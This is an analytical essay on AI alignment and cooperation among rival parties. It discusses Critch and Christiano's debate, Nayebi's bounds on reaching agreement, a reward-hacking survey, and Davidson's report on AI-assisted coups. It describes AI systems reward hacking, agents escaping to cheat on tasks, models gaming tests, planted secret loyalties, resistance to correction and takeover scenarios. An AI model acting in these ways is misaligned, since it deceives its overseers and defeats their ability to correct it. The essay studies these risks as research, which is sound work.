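Critics of AI mediation stress that somebody has to build the mediator and choose its aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Palomo Hernández's argument that the training data, the target and the method of combining opinions all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. The Habermas Machine aims to write statements that people will endorse, and a more capable system with the same aim might learn to win approval with vague or misleading statements. Tessler and colleagues looked for signs that political bias in the machine had shifted people's views and found none, but they tested only one system, on small groups.

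An AI representative has to understand the person it speaks for, and a mediator has to do what it has announced. Both require single-principal alignment, which means getting an AI to do what someone intends. A mediator between rivals also needs the trust of people who did not build it. Ann can decide for herself whether to trust her assistant, but if Alder builds a mediator, Birch has to be sure that Alder hasn't tampered with it. Checking might expose Alder's secrets, as data centre inspections might.

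A simple mediator is easier to trust. Ann and Ben could read Tennenholtz's one-rule program and see what it would do, which they could not do with a large neural network. But that program can only enforce a deal they have already found, and a more capable AI might find a better one.

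## Is cooperation among people really harder than aligning an AI to one person?

Even an AI that mediates between rivals depends on single-principal alignment, the problem of aligning an AI to one person. Some researchers conclude that this problem matters most, because AIs that reliably do what people want could help with the rest. Others reply that developers racing each other may not have time to solve it.

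### In theory

Serving many people can't be easier than serving one if the AI has to meet the same standard in both cases, but a group might ask for much less than one person does. Critch pointed out in his interview with the Future of Life Institute that almost everyone wants humanity to survive, and that we can ask whether AI has caused extinction without first agreeing on whose values it should follow. Keeping people alive is much easier to specify than what Ben may want, which is an AI that runs his business, writes letters in his voice and never does anything he would regret.

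People who all want to survive can still disagree about how much risk to take. In another of Critch's examples, some people would accept a 1% chance of dying to double their lifespan, and others would refuse. An AI project that exposed everyone to that gamble would divide them.

Survival also requires extreme reliability. Critch imagined people using AI for some operation a million times, when a single failure could be catastrophic. To be even 55% sure that nothing will go wrong, they need each operation to be about 99.99994% safe. If each is 99.99% safe and failures are independent, disaster is practically certain. Ben might tolerate an assistant that makes one bad mistake in 10,000 tasks, but a civilisation can't if each mistake could kill everyone. So a goal that is easy to state and agree on may still be very hard to achieve.

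### What agreement costs

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) analyzes how much harder it becomes to reach agreement as the number of parties and objectives grows. The model has $N$ agents, counting both people and AIs, and $M$ objectives, each of which gives every possible situation a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different information and beliefs about which situation they are in. They exchange messages until, for each objective, any two agents' expected scores are very likely to differ by no more than $\varepsilon$.

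Nayebi proved that in the worst case the agents must exchange at least of the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits, however intelligent they are and however they communicate. It is roughly as if every pair of agents had to compare notes on every objective, with each extra binary digit of precision costing another bit.

With one person and one AI, $N$ is 2, so if that person has 100 objectives, $MN^2$ is 400. If 19 people share an AI and a single objective, $N$ is 20 and $MN^2$ is again 400. By this measure, one person with many objectives can be as hard to satisfy as a large group with one. Nayebi concludes that having too many objectives is the surest way to cause inefficiency, and recommends looking for a small set of values that most people can accept.

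For a million agents with 100 objectives and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the minimum communication is modest, at about 80 megabytes per agent, ignoring constants. But the number of messages that Nayebi proved sufficient includes a term that grows as $N^7$, so doubling the number of agents multiplies that term by 128. The amount a large group actually needs could lie anywhere between the minimum and this much higher bound.

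The number of possible situations, $D$, can matter even more. Real people and AIs have limited computing power and learn from examples. For one family of procedures based on sampling, Nayebi found cases in which just two agents need a number of samples that grows like $e^D$. With only 20 possible situations, $e^D$ is already about 500 million. The agents need so many samples because some events are rare. If an AI does something dangerous in one situation out of a billion, a person testing it on random situations would need about a billion tests to expect to see it once.

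Those two agents can be one person and one AI, so the greatest difficulty in Nayebi's analysis already arises when aligning an AI to one person. Nayebi infers that *reward hacking*, in which an AI earns a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure, is unavoidable somewhere in a large enough space of situations. Developers should therefore focus their tests on the situations where a failure would do the most damage.

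These results measure how hard it is for agents to understand one another. The model leaves out most of what makes groups difficult, so the results don't show that aligning an AI to one person is the harder problem. All the agents judge a situation by the same scores, so they disagree about the facts and not about what they want. If we gave Ann and Ben separate objectives, agreement would mean only that everyone understood what Ann wanted, and Ben would still have no reason to give it to her. The agents are also honest, and Nayebi notes that strategic misreporting could only make agreement harder.

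The lower bounds also describe the worst case, and an AI that does a narrow job may never come close to it. They are best read as a warning that serving even one person can be very hard when that person cares about many things in many situations. We can't use them to judge whether Alder and Birch would find it easier to build loyal AIs or to stop racing.

### What companies are paid to solve

Critch's main argument, as he told the Future of Life Institute, is that companies would not neglect the problem of making an AI do what a customer wants, because solving it is so profitable. He counted the Netflix challenge, a contest to predict which films people would like, as an alignment problem. He expected companies to take care of robustness too, since Uber and Google can't sell products that fail whenever conditions change.

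He was more worried about hard problems that nobody makes money by solving, such as getting AIs with different owners to cooperate. If Uber's and Waymo's self-driving cars get in each other's way, a national regulator can impose rules on both companies, but no regulator can impose rules on every country's AI.

Critch compared the danger to what happens when a patient gets a huge medical bill because nobody asked the insurer to approve the visit. The clerk who booked it thought that was someone else's job. The doctor, the insurer or the patient could have checked. None of them wanted this to happen, and none was clearly to blame. Critch expects companies to face intense pressure over failures that are obviously their fault, but much less over failures that arise between companies, industries or countries.

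Critch's scores for how neglected each research field is fit this view better in his forecast for 2030. He predicted that interpretability would fall from 6 to 2 and computational social choice only from 5 to 4, which would reverse their order. He expected companies to invest in interpretability once it helped them develop products faster. Preference learning would fall to 0, while work on holding AI systems and their makers accountable would still score 5. These are one person's guesses, and he also gave research on avoiding side effects, another single/single field, a 4 for 2030, the same score as computational social choice.

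Critch also thought that progress on single-principal alignment could do harm. If companies can make powerful AIs obey their customers, they will release the AIs sooner, which leaves governments less time to negotiate treaties about how AIs are used.

Christiano disagreed in the debate over Critch's production web. He accepted that companies would want their AIs to behave as intended, but thought outside researchers could still make a big difference. Few people were working on alignment at the time, so each newcomer added a lot. A field is hard to expand quickly, so early research and training could help when money arrived later. And if AI advanced fast, companies that put off the problem might not have time to solve it before they needed the answer.

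His remaining reason, which bears directly on Critch's central argument, is that customers may be fairly happy with a misaligned AI as long as it looks good on every test they know how to run. Suppose Alder is choosing an AI to write software, and judges each one by whether its software passes a set of tests. One AI solves the problems properly. Another has learned to recognise the tests and produce whatever passes them. Alder can't tell the two apart, so it will buy the cheaper one. Competition improves AI only in ways that customers can detect, and they may be unable to detect the most dangerous kinds of misalignment.

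Critch replied that he wasn't asking Christiano to stop working on alignment. He wanted newcomers who cared about existential risk to consider problems involving many parties first, because almost nobody with that concern was working on them. He said he would change his mind if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what they wanted. But this test could not settle the disagreement, because Christiano expected the companies to try and worried that they would fail.

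### How the market has done by 2026

Leading developers have not solved the problem of aligning an AI to a single principal. When OpenAI's agents escaped to cheat on their tasks, they failed to do what their principal intended. The White House accord's promise about hacking would also be unnecessary if models reliably stayed within their instructions.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats this kind of cheating as a natural consequence of how developers train AI. Developers have to compress the complicated things people want into something simple, such as a single score or a check that an answer is correct. Training then pushes the model towards whatever earns the score. The survey also cites recent evidence that reward hacking generalises widely, so a model that cheats on programming exercises may cheat on other tasks too.

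This counts against the hope that the market would solve single-principal alignment in time. Developers had strong commercial reasons to fix the problem, since few businesses want an agent that breaks into other companies' computers. They haven't fixed it, even as their models have grown much more powerful. Christiano's worry about timing now looks better supported than when he raised it.

It doesn't refute everything Critch said. He predicted that companies would pay attention to single-principal alignment, which they could do without solving it. His prediction for preference learning was for 2030. And some failures may come from competition, if a developer knows a safer way to test its agents but skips it to keep up with rivals.

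We can separate these explanations by asking whether a developer already has a reliable method and lacks only the time to apply it. If so, racing is the main problem. Otherwise, the developer also needs research. The survey suggests that a lack of research is at least part of the problem, because the cheating comes from the training method and would not disappear if a developer had no rivals. But racing also leaves less time for that research.

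The market's record on cooperation is also mixed. Businesses will pay for agents that can share a calendar or a computing budget, and *Worse Together* found that simple changes made teams of such agents work much better. Companies therefore have commercial reasons to solve some multi-principal problems, at least when the people in conflict are all customers. They are more likely to neglect these problems when the parties are rivals, or when the people harmed aren't paying. The slowdown pledges of 2026 fit this pattern, since they have so far required little of the companies that made them.

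### Which problem comes first?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, has long argued that it is premature to fight over whose values an AI should have when nobody knows how to give it any values reliably. In one of his examples, someone asks a very powerful AI to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without causing a catastrophe. People have no political disagreements about this task, but nobody would know how to make sure that the AI did only that.

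This argument is strong. If Alder builds an AI that it can't control, it hardly matters whether Alder meant to enrich its shareholders or to serve all of humanity. An agreement with Birch about how to share the benefits would be just as useless.

Some people in the debate over the production web went further and suggested that aligning an AI to one person might also solve the problem of cooperation among people. If Ann and Ben each had a loyal and very capable AI, they could ask their AIs to design agents that cooperate, and the AIs would have a reason to do so because both owners would gain. One participant thought that reasonably effective alignment to one person would eliminate most of the risk, and that the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the humans developing AI.

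Critch thinks it would be a terrible idea to leave questions of social choice to future AIs, because people who have not studied those questions can't judge the answers. If Ann has never thought about what makes a bargain fair, she can't tell whether the bargain her AI has found is fair or favours the company that built the AI.

He also doubts that people will wait. In his Future of Life Institute interview, he considered a plan to build a superintelligent AI, align it with its creator, and then ask it how to organise society. He called this mathematically valid, but expected political tensions to rise as powerful institutions got closer to building one. If nobody has agreed on what the AI will do for everyone else, each institution has a strong reason to make sure it builds the AI itself.

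In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams take fewer risks when losing matters less to them. A believable promise that the winner's AI would benefit everyone could make losing matter less. The developers would then have more time to learn how to align any AI at all.

Such a promise needn't include a complete theory of human values. Alder and Birch could agree that each will get a substantial share of the benefits, and settle most of the details later. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to postpone those details, but not the agreement itself, which would make the rivals less desperate to win.

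The two sides also disagree about what is most likely to go wrong. In the debate, Critch gave at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He gave at most about a 3% chance that a single AI system would take over the world. Someone who thinks a takeover by misaligned AI is much more likely than that has good reason to put single-principal alignment first, even if they accept everything else Critch says about competition.

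### If the loyal AI serves only a few

Solving single-principal alignment could make cooperation harder, although so far it has looked like a gain for everyone, even if it isn't enough. In a 2025 report, Tom Davidson and colleagues argued that AI could help a small group, or even one person, seize power over a country. They were considering systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking.

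Even a dictator depends on other people today. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can delay orders and workers can strike. If AI can do their jobs and obeys only one person, this check on power disappears. A head of state could insist on military AI that puts their orders above the law. The head of an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which the models would build into the next generation and eventually into systems that armies buy. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup. Davidson and colleagues point out that a coup may not need many troops, since some have succeeded with only a few battalions.

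All three routes work better if the AI does exactly what its principal wants. The leader of a coup can't be sure that an unreliable AI will hand over the power it seizes, and better single-principal alignment removes that worry.

It also changes what the leader would get without anyone else's agreement. If a loyal AI lets Alder get 0.9 of the profit without Birch's help, Alder's share under Nash's rule rises from 0.5 to 0.95. A government that no longer needs its citizens to work, fight or pay taxes would have a similar advantage over them. It might still treat them well, but they would have little to bargain with.

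Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and a takeover by misaligned AI would destroy all of it. One commenter on the report's summary argued that a human takeover could then be good news if it ended the race. If there were a 30% chance of an AI takeover, a coup that prevented it would lose 10% of the future's value but avoid an expected loss of 30%.

This calculation assumes that the coup prevents an AI takeover. But its leader has to trust AI with enormous power and can't rely on many people to watch over it, since most would oppose the coup. That gives a misaligned AI an excellent opportunity to take over. If the AIs do hand power to the leader, they were probably well aligned to begin with, so the coup prevented a takeover that was already unlikely. The coup also might not end an international race. The 10% is only an assumption, and Davidson has argued elsewhere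 that one person taking over the world could be worse than an AI takeover.

An obvious safeguard is to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. This means giving it some concern for stakeholders as well as for its principal. But if developers give an AI firm values of its own and get them wrong, it may resist correction. An AI that simply obeys is easier to correct but also to misuse. Developers have to decide how far the AI should obey, so they can't perfect obedience first and leave other people's interests for later.

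Many of the other precautions help with both dangers. Auditors who look for hidden goals might find a loyalty that a company's chief executive planted, or one that arose by accident in training. Strong security makes it harder for people to tamper with a model, and monitoring can catch the model acting suspiciously. Leaders who don't know who will end up with the most powerful AI also have a selfish reason to support such checks, at least until one of them is confident of winning.

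### What would change each side's mind

Critch and Christiano agree that companies want AIs that work, but disagree about whether this incentive will make them safe enough. Incidents in ordinary commercial use could help settle this. If serious violations of instructions become rarer with each generation of models, mainly because customers demand it, Critch's confidence in the market would look justified. If customers grow happier while independent auditors keep finding the same hidden failures, that would support Christiano.

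They may also disagree about how much work it takes to keep an AI aligned. In Critch's story, boards tell their automated chief executives to stop checking in because the meetings slow the company down. One participant in the debate wondered how hard those check-ins were supposed to be. If a small team can realign a highly capable AI in a couple of days, then companies that skip the work are giving in to competition, and better institutions could stop them. If the work takes a large fraction of the effort that went into training the AI, better alignment methods are needed most. Evaluators with access to a developer's systems could record how much work realignment takes as models improve.

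The idea that loyal AIs will work out cooperation by themselves can also be tested. *CoopEval* gave its agents the means to make deals binding. A harder experiment would use agents whose owners have truly conflicting interests and leave the agents to invent their own arrangements. If the agents regularly made deals and kept them, there would be less reason to study cooperation separately. If they kept defecting even though they understood what they were losing, Critch's case would be stronger.

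People who expect leaders to stop in time assume that those leaders will get honest warnings and act on them. Suppose every leading developer agreed that the danger was high, and evaluators confirmed that each was being careful. If one of them raced ahead anyway, it would be hard to blame misaligned AI or a lack of information. If they all held back, competition would look less powerful than Critch fears.

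Whether it is safe to solve single-principal alignment first depends partly on whether outsiders can detect a secret loyalty. To test this, one team could plant secret loyalties in some models but not others, and a second team could try to identify the altered models. If the second team succeeded even with much weaker AI tools than the first, a breakthrough in making AI obedient would be less dangerous to everyone else. If the second team kept failing, people would have a strong reason to settle who controls the most powerful AI before anyone learns how to make it perfectly loyal.
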